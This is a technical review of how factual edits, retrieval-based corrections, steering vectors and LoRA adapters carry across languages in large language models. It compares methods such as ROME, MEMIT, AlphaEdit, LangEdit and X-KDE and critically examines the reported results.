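In a control with 21 facts, much of the mismatch appeared even when the language stayed the same. Editing a fact through an English paraphrase gave a direction mismatch of 0.718. Reversing the English sentence ("Y is the capital of X" instead of "The capital of X is Y") gave 0.829, about the same as translating it into German (0.826). The mismatch was larger for Urdu (0.920), Hindi (0.941) and Chinese (1.031).

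Edits made with one English wording often work with another. ROME, for example, reached 96% on paraphrases with GPT-2 XL. So a mismatch of around 0.7 probably doesn't prevent transfer. The additional mismatch in the more distant languages still needs explaining. It averages about 0.25, which is clearly larger than chance.

In Gemma, English edits with AlphaEdit shifted CounterFact answers by 13.8 in English, 8.6 in Hindi and 9.9 in Urdu, even though the keys generally overlap less in Gemma than in Llama. These edits seem more likely to have disrupted the model's preferences in general than to have transferred between languages, because Urdu edits shifted German answers by 13.2 but Urdu answers by only 1.9. The paper reports no locality scores, which could help test this explanation.

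### Evidence that languages share recall

Experiments that trace how a model recalls a fact suggest that storage is shared across languages. Hu and colleagues instead conclude from the evidence above that a model stores each fact separately in each language.

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied EuroLLM-9B, XGLM-7.5B and mT5-xl. They copied the hidden state of the last token from an English prompt into a prompt in another language, one layer at a time. Two of their examples show what this can reveal:

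- The English prompt is "France's capital is" and the Spanish one asks for the capital of Germany. Copying at the right layer produces "Berlin", in English. The copied state carries the request for a capital and the choice of English, but it doesn't yet contain an answer. The model gets that from the Spanish word for Germany.
- The Spanish prompt asks for the official language of France instead. Copying from the same English prompt at a somewhat earlier layer produces "París", in Spanish. At that point, the state contains only the request for a capital.

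A request formed in English can therefore retrieve a fact from a subject written in Spanish. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the representations of subject and relation are largely independent of language, while the last step, producing the answer, is specific to each language. The two-stage order held in EuroLLM and XGLM, but in mT5 the request and the language arrived at about the same layers. The experiments used only facts that the model already answered correctly, and they left out languages with too few such facts (EuroLLM got 2,332 facts right in English and 31 in Farsi). They therefore show that recall is shared across languages when it succeeds, but they don't measure how often it succeeds.

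Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. When the model answered correctly in a language other than English, the logit lens typically showed the English answer first, around layer 21 of 28, and the answer in the target language only in the last layers. But most answers were wrong. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle of the network but the model failed to convert it into the target language. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never formed.

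Adding the average difference in activations between translation prompts and recall prompts at layer 21 raised the share of successful conversions from 40% to 68%, so the conversion failures aren't simply a lack of vocabulary. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) also reports that exploring a question in several languages improved performance in every model tested. Both results fit the view that models hold facts they fail to retrieve in some languages.

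### Same answer, different storage

Consistent answers across languages are weak evidence for shared storage on their own, because a model could have learned the same fact separately in each language. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) used edits to distinguish shared from separate storage. They took 500 facts that a model recalled correctly in a given language, edited the model to give false answers, and checked whether those answers also appeared in 12 other languages. The models had 7 billion parameters and included BLOOM, Qwen, Llama 2 and Mistral.

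Agreement was more common than transfer in every model. BLOOM had the best results between languages with different scripts. Of the facts it recalled in one language, it recalled 36% in the other, but only 8.4% of edits carried over. Mistral had the best results between languages that share a script, with 54.7% agreement and 37.6% transfer. Language pairs can also rank differently on the two measures. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian agreed more with Latin-script languages than with one another, but edits transferred better among the three.

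(The abstract's claim that full sharing could improve accuracy in a model's best language by up to 150% doesn't match the paper's own numbers. On average, the models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language and 27.6% in their best one, so the possible gain is just over half.)

Ifergan and colleagues call script the dominant factor in whether an edit transfers between languages. Script probably matters because languages that share one also share tokens. However, 28% of BLOOM's Italian edits also transferred to Hindi, which uses a different script. Transfer between Hindi and Bengali was also relatively high in BLOOM and Mistral. The paper treats these two languages as sharing a script, but they use different ones.

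Hindi and Urdu are a better test because they have nearly the same grammar and everyday vocabulary but different scripts. Verma and colleagues attribute poor transfer to differences in language structure, such as word order. If that were the cause, edits should transfer well between these two languages. But in their CounterFact results for ROME on Llama, Hindi edits shifted Hindi answers by 0.73 and Urdu answers by only 0.07, and Urdu edits transferred no better to Hindi. This failure is better explained by script than by grammar. With AlphaEdit, however, Hindi edits shifted Urdu answers by 0.71, nearly as much as Hindi ones (0.82), so script can't be the whole explanation either.

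### How recall can be shared while edits fail

These findings conflict only if an editing method changes the model in the same place where languages share a fact. Editing methods attach a new value to one key, and different keys can produce the same value. Suppose a matrix has a single row, $W = (1 \;\; 1)$, and the key for the Space Needle is $(1, 0)$ in English and $(0, 1)$ in Hindi. Both keys give the value 1, which stands for Seattle, so every later layer receives the same input in both languages. If the fact is then edited in English to have the value 5, for Paris, ROME's update with $C$ as the identity turns the matrix into $(5 \;\; 1)$, which gives 5 for the English key but still gives 1 for the Hindi key.

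The two languages had the same value before the edit and could share all the later steps of recall. Their values now differ because the edit changed only the mapping from the English key. Real models have plenty of room for different keys to produce the same value, since $W$ in Llama-3.1-8B turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096. The example doesn't prove that real models work this way, but it shows why an edit that fails in another language is poor evidence for separate storage. Verma and colleagues also say their results don't rule out shared representations.

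In Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, the edits still failed after alignment had raised $\alpha$ above 0.5, so wrong keys can't be the only obstacle. The later, language-specific steps probably matter too. Fierro and colleagues found that MLPs in later layers help produce the answer in EuroLLM and XGLM, especially outside English, and they recommend editing those layers as well. A change optimised to produce the English word "Paris" may also be too specific to English to produce the Hindi word. German spells many names the same way as English, so the edit can succeed there without any conversion.

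Researchers could separate these causes by combining the two kinds of experiment. After an English edit, they could copy the edited hidden state of "Space Needle" from an English prompt into a Hindi question. This would deliver the whole change regardless of the Hindi key. If the model then answered "Paris" in Hindi, the key would be the main obstacle. Otherwise, the problem would lie in the change itself or in the layers that turn it into an answer.

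## Making an edit hold in several languages

If an English edit does not change the model's answers in Hindi, the obvious remedy is to make the edit in Hindi too. This requires a correct translation of the fact for every language, and the work grows with the number of languages. LangEdit, an editor designed for this situation, takes about 26 minutes to write 100 facts into Llama3-8B on one A100 GPU, so writing the same facts in 12 languages would take about five hours.

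The edits can also interfere with one another. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, compared editing a fact only in the test language with editing it in English and Chinese together. The scores average four measures (the edited question, paraphrases, unrelated facts and multi-step questions), in percent of exact matches:

| Model | Editor | English, edited alone | English, edited with Chinese | Chinese, edited alone | Chinese, edited with English |
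|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ROME | 65.8 | 54.8 | 53.7 | 46.3 |
| | MEMIT | 68.2 | 58.6 | 62.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | ROME | 67.6 | 54.0 | 67.2 | 57.2 |
| | MEMIT | 69.1 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 69.1 |

On a similar test with 12 languages edited together, Llama averaged 51.5% with MEMIT and only 16.9% with ROME.

Hu and colleagues found that the Chinese and English updates were nearly orthogonal, but the updates can still interfere with each other because each can act on the other's key.

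### LangEdit: protecting earlier edits

LangEdit, from Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, builds on AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit computes its projection $P$ once, from Wikipedia facts, and protects earlier edits only through a penalty. LangEdit recomputes the projection before every batch, so that it also excludes the directions used by the keys of all earlier edits. With $P_{t-1}$ for this new projection, $K_t$ for the keys of the new batch and $R_t$ for the changes they need, the update is

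$$\Delta W_t = R_tK_t^\top P_{t-1}\,(K_tK_t^\top P_{t-1} + I)^{-1}$$

(Some of the paper's intermediate equations print the projection to the left of $\Delta W$, where the dimensions don't match. The formula above has it on the correct side.)

Suppose each key has three numbers, and the Wikipedia facts use only the third direction. The first edit is in English and has the key $(1, 0, 0)$. The second is in Chinese and has the key $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The table shows how much of the Chinese change each method writes at each of these two keys.

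| Method | At the Chinese key | At the English key |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed projection without a penalty | 50% | 30% |
| AlphaEdit | 45% | 16% |
| LangEdit | 39% | 0% |

LangEdit protects the English edit but writes less of the Chinese one. The protection is exact only if the earlier keys lie entirely outside the directions left for later edits. Real keys rarely leave many directions completely unused, so in practice the protection depends on which small eigenvalues the software treats as zero. Each batch of 100 facts can also use up to 100 more directions, which leaves less room for later batches.

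Sun and colleagues traced where Llama3-8B recalls facts in six languages. In all six, the strongest effects were at the subject's last token in the early layers, so LangEdit can edit the same layers for every language. They then edited 400 facts in each of English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese, in batches of 100. These are the results after all 2,400 edits, in percent. XTREME is the average F1 score on four multilingual tasks: inference, paraphrase recognition, question answering and finding names in text.

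| Method | Llama3-8B, new answers | Unrelated facts | XTREME | Qwen2.5-7B, new answers | XTREME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 31.2 | 31.9 | 69.3 | 33.5 | 71.9 |
| ROME | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| MEMIT | 1.5 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| RECT | 2.9 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 80.0 | 72.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 30.9 | 60.6 | 93.5 | 73.0 |
| LangEdit | 82.5 | 31.9 | 66.2 | 93.9 | 74.1 |

(RECT keeps only the largest relative weight changes and discards the rest. The unedited models probably score above 30% on the new answers because the measure gives credit for single tokens.)

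ROME and MEMIT ruined both Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but the number of edits that is safe differs between models. After 1,600 MEMIT edits in Chinese and English, Llama3-8B scored only 15.6 on XTREME, while Qwen2.5-7B still scored 73.4 and gave 76% of the new answers correctly.

Most of the improvement over these methods comes from AlphaEdit. LangEdit improves on AlphaEdit by 2.2 points on new answers and 5.7 on XTREME for Llama, but by only 0.4 and about 1 for Qwen. LangEdit's XTREME score for Qwen had a standard deviation of 1.3 points between runs, so the XTREME gain for Qwen may be noise.

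It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from editing in different languages. LangEdit's algorithm doesn't use the language of a batch, so it protects an earlier English batch from a later English one just as it would from a later batch in another language. Sun and colleagues measured interference by comparing the multilingual models with models that AlphaEdit had edited in only one language. AlphaEdit's multilingual model scored 3 to 15 points lower on XTREME, depending on the language. But the single-language models had apparently received 400 edits instead of 2,400, so the number of edits alone could explain the gap. Making 2,400 edits in English would have separated the effect of the number of edits from the effect of mixing languages. Shuffling the order of the languages made little difference.

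Sun and colleagues tested two variants of AlphaEdit on Llama. The first computed the updates for each language separately and added them up. The edited model gave 45% of the new answers and scored 14.5 on XTREME, so separately computed updates are evidently not safe to combine, whether or not they are nearly orthogonal. The second variant edited only in English and used Google Translate for the other languages. It got 63% of the new answers right, fewer than LangEdit, but its XTREME score of 75.5 was well above LangEdit's. An operator who can translate questions and answers may therefore not need to edit in every language.

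LangEdit's edits also partly transferred to unedited languages. In a test within the Romance languages, accuracy on the new answers was 56% in both French and Spanish, up from 32% before editing. In a Germanic test, it was 56 to 59% in English, German and Dutch, up from about 31%. These gains are roughly half of those from editing a language directly. Neither test included AlphaEdit or Chinese, so the results don't show whether LangEdit's edits transfer better than AlphaEdit's, or whether they transfer to distant languages.

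The unrelated-facts score barely changed, but it comes from zsRE's easy locality test. The study didn't measure fluency or grammar. It also stopped at 2,400 edits, so it doesn't show how LangEdit behaves once unused directions become scarce.

### Editing what the languages share

A single change that works in every language would avoid competing edits. Zhang and colleagues propose LU-LAFNs, a method that identifies neurons that respond to a fact in all the languages being edited. For each language, it runs 30 paraphrases of the question through the model and keeps the neurons that fire often. The neurons kept in every language are called "language-agnostic factual neurons".

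The method then learns one set of changes to these neurons' activations that produces the right answer in each language, and stores it under the subject's names. When a question contains one of those names, such as "Space Needle", the model adds the changes at the name's last token. The weights stay the same, so the edit is in effect a steering vector for a single fact.

After Llama-3.1-8B was edited in English and Chinese, exact accuracy was 98.9% in English and 84.0% in Chinese, compared with 80.4% and 75.2% for MEMIT. Editing in both languages no longer hurt either one. With 12 languages, the average over the four measures was 71.0%.

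The shared neurons may have little to do with this success. On Llama, choosing the same number of neurons at random lowered the average score only from 74.9 to 74.7, and changing all of them gave 74.9. The random control is weaker than it looks, because LU-LAFNs selects 68% of the neurons in each edited layer and a random selection of that size includes many of the same ones. LU-LAFNs still scored 70.3 when it used only the 5% most consistent neurons, but the paper doesn't report a score for a random 5%, which would be a better comparison. For now, the shared set of changes and the external storage are more likely explanations.

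The 100% score on unrelated facts also follows from the design, since questions about other subjects never trigger the change. The greater risk is to other facts about the Space Needle, such as its height. A term in the training objective is meant to protect these facts, but this test doesn't cover them. The name must match exactly, which is a problem in languages such as Russian or Turkish, where a name's ending changes with its role in the sentence. An operator still needs the fact and the subject's name in every language. On questions that required reasoning from the new fact, exact accuracy was below 4% in both languages. The main experiments don't include general benchmarks or long sequences of edits.

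*MEMLA* (2024) changes the weights instead. It estimates how much each MLP neuron contributes to the correct answer, and separates neurons that matter in every language from those that matter in only one. Each group gets its own LoRA update, with a mask $M$ that sets the update to zero for all other neurons:

$$\Delta W = (B_sA_s)\odot M_s + (B_iA_i)\odot M_i$$

Here $s$ stands for language-specific and $i$ for language-independent. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) also tries to locate such neurons, combining a similar contribution score with an estimate of its uncertainty.

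The *MEMLA* experiments used mGPT, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters. After English edits, MEMLA's average success rate in 11 other languages was 74.4%, compared with 70.5% for MEMIT and 71.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. After Chinese edits, the rates were 65.5% for MEMLA, 58.5% for MEMIT and 58.0% for fine-tuning. The results don't include the unedited model, so it is hard to tell how much of this success is due to transfer.

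The paper also claims that MEMLA preserves unrelated knowledge, but the results vary by language. After Chinese edits, MEMLA's score on neighbouring facts was much higher than MEMIT's in Chinese (43.6 against 21.4) and Japanese (43.2 against 13.9), but lower in nine of the other ten languages, including Korean (3.9 against 13.8). Models edited with MEMLA did better than those edited with ROME or MEMIT on two general benchmarks, ANLI and PIQA, but both are in English, so they don't measure damage to other languages.

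Putting the new fact in the prompt worked much better than any of these edits. With IKE, which adds the fact and a few worked examples, the average success rate in the 11 languages was 92.3% for English facts. The paper treats this as an upper bound because IKE doesn't change the model's stored knowledge, but that doesn't matter to someone who only needs correct answers.

### Supplying the fact with the question

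ReMaKE, the multilingual retrieval method, places the closest stored correction before the question. When Zhang and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.1-8B, the model gave the exact new answer only 16% of the time in English and 20% in Chinese. IKE also puts the new fact in the prompt but did much better, which suggests that ReMaKE's low scores come less from using the prompt than from how the prompt presents the fact. In these tests, ReMaKE's context was only a retrieved question and answer for each language, without worked examples.

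X-KDE trains the model to use such corrections. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, fine-tuned models in two stages:

1. The model sees a correction in one language and a question in another, and learns to answer in the language of the question. Other examples pair a correction with an unrelated question, so that the model learns when to ignore it.
2. The model learns to prefer the correct answer in the target language over its own flawed attempts, such as answers in the wrong language.

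New corrections then go into an external memory, without further training. The table shows Llama2-Chat-7B's scores after English edits, measured as percentage word overlap with the expected answer. LTE, an earlier method, trains on corrections in only one language.

| Method | English, new answer | Chinese, new answer | Chinese, unrelated facts | Chinese, reasoning from the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
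| MEMIT | 95.2 | 52.1 | 98.8 | 52.2 |
| IKE | 99.6 | 67.8 | 64.5 | 59.0 |
| LTE | 99.9 | 76.9 | 87.0 | 67.5 |
| X-KDE | 99.9 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 77.4 |

X-KDE's 18-point lead over LTE on new Chinese answers comes from the cross-lingual examples in its training data. When Wu and colleagues removed those examples, X-KDE scored the same as LTE. Across 11 languages other than English, X-KDE averaged 89% on new answers, compared with 78% for LTE and 56% for MEMIT. The largest gain over LTE was in Thai, from 62% to 90%.

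Putting a correction in front of every question can worsen answers about unrelated facts, as IKE's low score on them shows. ReMaKE avoids this by adding a correction only when it finds one that matches the question, and X-KDE avoids it by training the model to ignore irrelevant corrections.

X-KDE's training has side effects even before anyone makes an edit. Llama 2's scores on two English tests of everyday reasoning fell, from 64.2 to 59.5 on CommonSenseQA and from 66.4 to 61.6 on PIQA, although its MMLU score rose by about 3 points. Its score on a Chinese version of CommonSenseQA rose from 4.7 to 45.1. The original score is far below chance, so much of that gain probably comes from answering in the expected form rather than better reasoning. The evaluation tests general abilities only in English and Chinese and doesn't measure fluency or grammar separately.

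Wu and colleagues also tested up to 1,000 edits. When they added edits one after another, MEMIT remained stable only up to about ten. In the LangEdit study, Qwen withstood 1,600 MEMIT edits, but it was a different model and the edits were made in only 16 updates of 100 facts each, so the two results are compatible. X-KDE degraded least as the number of simultaneous edits grew. Its weights don't change with each edit, so its decline probably comes from finding or applying the wrong correction.

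Later retrieval methods address some of these weaknesses. Durrani and colleagues describe Mello-CL, whose cross-lingual search finds more of the relevant corrections in low-resource languages, and MQA-KEAL, which links several stored facts to answer multi-step questions. Storage and response time still grow with the number of corrections.

When an operator controls the prompt and has a modest number of facts to correct, including the corrected facts with the question is the best-supported option to try first, and it is easy to undo. Editing the weights makes more sense when other people will run the model without the external memory that supplies those facts.

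### Steering towards consistent answers

A model can also answer the same question differently in different languages even when no single fact needs editing. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four models the same questions repeatedly in six languages and compared how often each answer came up. He measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical answer distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For example, if a model is asked about a chess player's citizenship ten times in each language, and answers Russia 8 times and France twice in English but Russia 4 times and France 6 times in Spanish, the distance is 0.35.

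The average distance between languages ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. It was much larger for occupations (0.41) than for capitals (0.13), where usually only one answer is correct.

Manev then tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in Bulgarian, German or Spanish. Manev computed a DiffMean steering vector from English multiple-choice questions whose two options were the model's usual answer in English and its usual answer in the target language. Manev compared this vector with a LoRA update trained on the same pairs, and with a prompt telling the model to take the perspective of a typical person from Bulgaria, Germany or Spain.

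| Method | Distance to Bulgarian | Distance to German | Distance to Spanish | Average change on ordinary facts | Local option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.466 | – | 32.7% |
| Prompt | 0.490 | 0.396 | 0.411 | 0.003 | 86.0% |
| Steering | 0.504 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.018 | 33.3% |
| LoRA | 0.501 | 0.458 | 0.462 | 0.002 | 32.7% |

These results are for one of three ways of forming the pairs. The test sets contain only about 25 subjects per language, so the differences between the three methods may not be reliable. The damage to ordinary facts is clearer. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector moved the answers for 182 subjects further from the target and improved only 36. Manev also reports that steering too strongly at the wrong layer can cause hallucinations and unstable text, but the study doesn't score fluency. All of the questions after steering were in English,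 so the study doesn't show how the vectors affect prompts in other languages.

The last column comes from 50 questions per country about daily life, such as what to do with empty plastic bottles (in Germany, return them for the deposit). The prompt does better here partly because the questions address the reader as "you" without saying where "you" live, and only the prompt supplies the country. The prompt's score of 86% shows that Gemma knows many local customs, but the comparison is unfair to steering and LoRA, which learned only from pairs of facts.

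### When answers should differ

Manev aims to reproduce the answers that the model would give in another language, and those answers may be wrong. If Gemma knows less about a subject in Bulgarian, moving its English answers closer to the Bulgarian ones could make them worse. The study measures similarity and doesn't focus on accuracy. A prompt that asks what a typical German would consider factual could also bring in common misconceptions.

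If a model names different capitals of Azerbaijan in different languages, at least one answer is wrong. But if a person has two citizenships, either can be a correct answer, and the best fix may be to let the model give both (Manev prompted for exactly one).

Local conventions depend on where someone is, which their language doesn't reliably indicate. Manev's prompt for Spanish specifies Spain, but a user in Mexico may also ask in Spanish, and someone living in Germany may ask in English. Naming the place in the question or the stored fact is therefore safer. Speakers of the same language may need different answers for "the emergency number", but "the emergency number in Germany" should have the same answer in every language, so an operator can edit it in all of them without erasing a legitimate difference.

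## Adapting a model to a language with low-rank updates

Editing and retrieval can correct particular facts, but they do little to improve a model's overall ability in a language such as Basque or Swahili. The usual remedy is more training. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token in ordinary text in that language, while instruction tuning trains it on example tasks and their answers. Either kind can change all the weights, which takes a lot of compute and can damage other abilities. The alternative is to freeze the weights and train a LoRA update, also called an adapter.

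### How LoRA works

For a frozen matrix $W$ with input $x$, LoRA computes the output

$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

$A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the rank, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the output. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ each hold half of the 65,536 trained numbers for a $4096 \times 4096$ matrix. Rank-8 adapters on every attention and MLP matrix of Llama-3.1-8B have 21 million entries, or 0.26% of the model's size.

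The operator chooses $\alpha$ in the scaling factor $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank. At $\alpha = 16$, the factor is 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32, so raising the rank without changing $\alpha$ shrinks the contribution of each rank-one piece. Many researchers therefore set $\alpha$ to twice the rank, which keeps the factor at 2.

Training normally starts with small random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product $BA$ is then zero, and the model begins exactly as it was. The zeros can't go in both matrices. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$, the gradients for the two matrices are

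$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,g\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^\top g\,x^\top$$

With $B$ initialized to zero, the first training step changes only $B$, and $A$ starts to change at the second step. If $A$ were also zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

After training, an operator can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. An operator can't merge trained steering functions such as ReCoVeR+ into the weights this way, because they act on the hidden state.

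### Choosing the rank, the layers and the matrices

In *MoE-LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation*, Srivastava, Dag and colleagues (2026) compared six ranks by continuing to pretrain Llama-3.1-8B on ten languages. For each test and language, they ordered the ranks from best (1) to worst (6), then averaged the positions over plain LoRA and five more complex methods.

| Rank | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
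|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position | 2.49 | 2.81 | 2.72 | 3.49 | 4.49 | 5.00 |

Low ranks did best, and they also train the fewest parameters, just 5.2 million for plain LoRA at rank 2. But each run lasted only 3.6 hours, and higher ranks may need longer training to show a benefit. All the runs also used the same learning rate. The scaling factor stayed at 2 for nearly all the methods, but a rank-64 update is the sum of 32 times as many rank-one matrices as a rank-2 update, so it can change the model more in the same number of steps. High ranks might therefore need a lower learning rate.

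In instruction tuning, the rank seems to matter little. Wijewardhana, Reyes and Ranathunga (2026), in *Which LoRA?*, trained the same model on the inference test XNLI at ranks 8, 16 and 32. They report that scores in Urdu, Swahili and Hindi dip at rank 16 and peak at rank 32. This pattern appears to come from an averaging mistake, since their figure for rank 8 is the Urdu average over all three ranks, and their figure for rank 16 is the Swahili average. For plain LoRA, the average over the three languages is 70.1 at rank 8, 68.9 at rank 16 and 68.8 at rank 32. Scores in the main experiments typically varied by one to three points between repeated runs, so these differences mean little.

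Adapting only some layers worked badly in the same study. With adapters in layers 22 to 31 alone, the Urdu score was 51.7, compared with 67.2 for all layers. The English score also fell, from 89.4 to 68.8, so the main problem was probably learning the task in either language. Training only late layers may be enough to control which language a model answers in, but not to teach it a new task. This would be compatible with the result of Tamo and colleagues, who trained only the final layers of a model and got it to answer in the right language without losing accuracy.

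There is less evidence on which matrices to adapt. In Llama-3.1-8B, adapters on the attention matrices alone have about a third as many parameters as adapters on both the attention and MLP matrices. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) adapted all of these matrices because adapting fewer gave weaker translations in early trials. In the search by Wijewardhana and colleagues, adapting all matrices also gave the best results for four of five methods.

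Su and Cheng (2026), in *PatMT2*, preferred to apply low-rank updates only to the attention layers. They trained a translation model with 7 billion parameters on patents in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, and its average BLEU rose from 34.6 to 43.4. They then tried one sentence for each of 38 languages not in the training data. The model handled 34 correctly. It got stuck repeating itself in Tibetan, Mongolian and Tamil (one Tamil word came out 1,949 times), and for Uyghur it translated the instruction instead of the sentence.

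The paper says that the choice of which matrices to adapt has a measurable effect on how well a model retains other languages, but its experiments don't show this. Forgetting was worse under an earlier recipe with adapters on all matrices, but that recipe also used a higher rank, a higher learning rate and a different prompt, and 8.8% of its short training examples were corrupted. The paper later describes the comparison as experience rather than a controlled test. It also doesn't report how the original model did on the four failed languages, so the patent training may not have caused the failures. Adapting all matrices therefore remains the better-supported default.

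### Do newer variants of LoRA help?

Wijewardhana and colleagues also compared LoRA with four popular variants. DoRA trains the length and direction of the weights separately. AdaLoRA starts with a higher rank and removes the least useful directions, so important matrices keep more directions. PiSSA applies SVD to $W$, trains the part with the largest singular values and freezes the rest. VeRA freezes one random pair $A$ and $B$, shares it across layers and trains only vectors that rescale it.

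The table shows F1 scores on XNLI after training with 1% of the examples in the target language and the rest in English. The second column gives the average of the Urdu, Swahili and Hindi scores. The DoRA and LoRA results are both for rank 8.

| Method | Target languages | English | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 68.8 | 89.4 | 46 |
| DoRA | 68.6 | 89.7 | 110 |
| AdaLoRA | 67.9 | 89.2 | 45 |
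| PiSSA | 67.3 | 88.5 | 77 |
| VeRA | 66.6 | 86.8 | 46 |

(PiSSA took longer because its best setting used five passes through the data instead of three.)

The paper concludes that the variants have no significant advantage over plain LoRA. That holds with 1% target-language examples, but with 10%, DoRA and PiSSA averaged about 68.5 and LoRA about 64.5. The significance test apparently pooled languages whose scores differ by about ten points, which would make a four-point gap hard to detect. Plain LoRA is still a sensible first choice, because DoRA takes more than twice as long to train and no variant was clearly better on a question-answering test, but the study doesn't show that the variants are equivalent to it.

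### One adapter, many adapters or routed experts

When many languages share one adapter, they all depend on the same few directions, and an update that helps Finnish may hurt Thai. An operator can avoid this by training a separate adapter for each language. At rank 2, 200 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B would have about 1 billion parameters, although each request would use only 5.2 million of them. But training on one language would then no longer improve results in related languages, and the operator would need to detect the language of every request.

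Routed adapters are a compromise. They consist of several small LoRA updates, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert contributes for each input:

$$y = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\omega_e(x)\,B_eA_ex$$

Suppose two experts would change the output by $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. If the router gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for a Spanish token, the change is $(1.8, 0.4)$. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8 for a Hindi token, it is $(0.4, 3.2)$. In most such methods, any specialisation develops during training, without anyone assigning experts to languages.

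Most methods of this kind come from work on learning several tasks at once. To see whether they help with languages, Srivastava and colleagues compared seven of them with plain LoRA in 146 training runs on Llama-3.1-8B. They picked five promising configurations from 132 short runs on ten languages and added plain LoRA at ranks 2 and 4. They then trained each of these seven configurations once on 96 languages and once on 200.

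The evaluation used four benchmarks. Belebele tests reading comprehension, and SIB-200 and Taxi1500 test text classification. FLORES was used to test how well the model predicts the text of reference translations, rather than how well it translates.

The table ranks the seven configurations and the unadapted model by their average position over all four benchmarks. The other columns show the median change in accuracy from the unadapted model, in percentage points.

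| Configuration | Place, 96 languages | Place, 200 languages | Belebele, 96 | Belebele, 200 | SIB-200, 96 | SIB-200, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOELoRA, 32 experts | 1 | 4 | −2.3 | −1.8 | +3.4 | −1.5 |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 2 | 6 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −13.2 |
| MOELoRA, 16 experts | 3 | 8 | −2.0 | −2.4 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| MTL-LoRA | 4 | 5 | −2.5 | −2.2 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| *Unadapted model* | 5 | 3 | – | – | – | – |
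| HydraLoRA | 6 | 1 | −1.7 | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.9 |
| AdaMoE | 7 | 7 | −3.4 | −3.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 8 | 2 | −2.3 | −2.7 | −4.9 | −4.4 |

All 14 trained models got worse at reading comprehension. The median losses of 1.4 to 3.4 points are larger than they look, because the unadapted model scored only about 20 points above chance. Thirteen of the 14 predicted the FLORES text significantly better, but the median improvements were only about 0.4 to 1.4%. Plain LoRA showed the same pattern as the routed methods, so routing isn't the cause. On Taxi1500, no configuration was significantly worse than the unadapted model, and at 200 languages only the two plain LoRA models were significantly better.

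Languages in which the model was initially weak gained most. On Belebele, FLORES and SIB-200, the correlation between a language's starting score and its gain was between −0.58 and −0.80. Some of this could be noise, since a language that scores low by chance will tend to improve on the next test. But the pattern persisted when Srivastava and colleagues took the starting score from a different benchmark. This check can't rule out that, on Belebele, the weakest languages may simply have lost the least, because a model that is already guessing in a language can't get much worse. That explanation doesn't apply to FLORES, where nearly every language improved.

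The weakest languages had very little training text. The smallest had about four sequences of 1,024 tokens in the 200-language set, and no run covered more than 61% of that set. Any improvement in such a language must come mostly from text in other languages.

The ranking of the methods is much less reliable than these general patterns. The study used one model and trained each configuration once per language set. Plain LoRA at ranks 2 and 4 processed practically the same amount of data, yet their SIB-200 results at 200 languages differ by almost nine points, and their overall places nearly swap between the two language sets. Variation between training runs could explain this, but only repeated runs would show whether it does. The short runs didn't predict the order either, as the configuration that came first in them finished third of the five routed ones on both language sets.

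The runs also had equal training time rather than equal data. At 200 languages, plain LoRA processed 2.4 billion tokens and MOELoRA with 32 experts only 0.5 billion. This is a fair comparison for an operator with a fixed number of GPU hours, but it doesn't show which method learns most from the same text. It also leaves out separate adapters for each language, so it's unclear whether those would have avoided the losses.

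### Whether to mix in English

The 200-language training set contained only 31 English documents. Experiments on Basque suggest that leaving out English can harm the adapted model. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on about 4.7 billion tokens of Basque. In some runs, English made up 20% of the training text.

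They measured three things. The first is perplexity on Basque text, where lower is better. The second is performance on the Basque tasks, which are four sets of multiple-choice questions. The third, Copain (the column "Cop." in the paper's tables), tests whether a model can work out a task from examples, without needing any particular language. For instance, the model is given several lists of three numbers, each followed by its largest number, and must then give the largest number in a new list.

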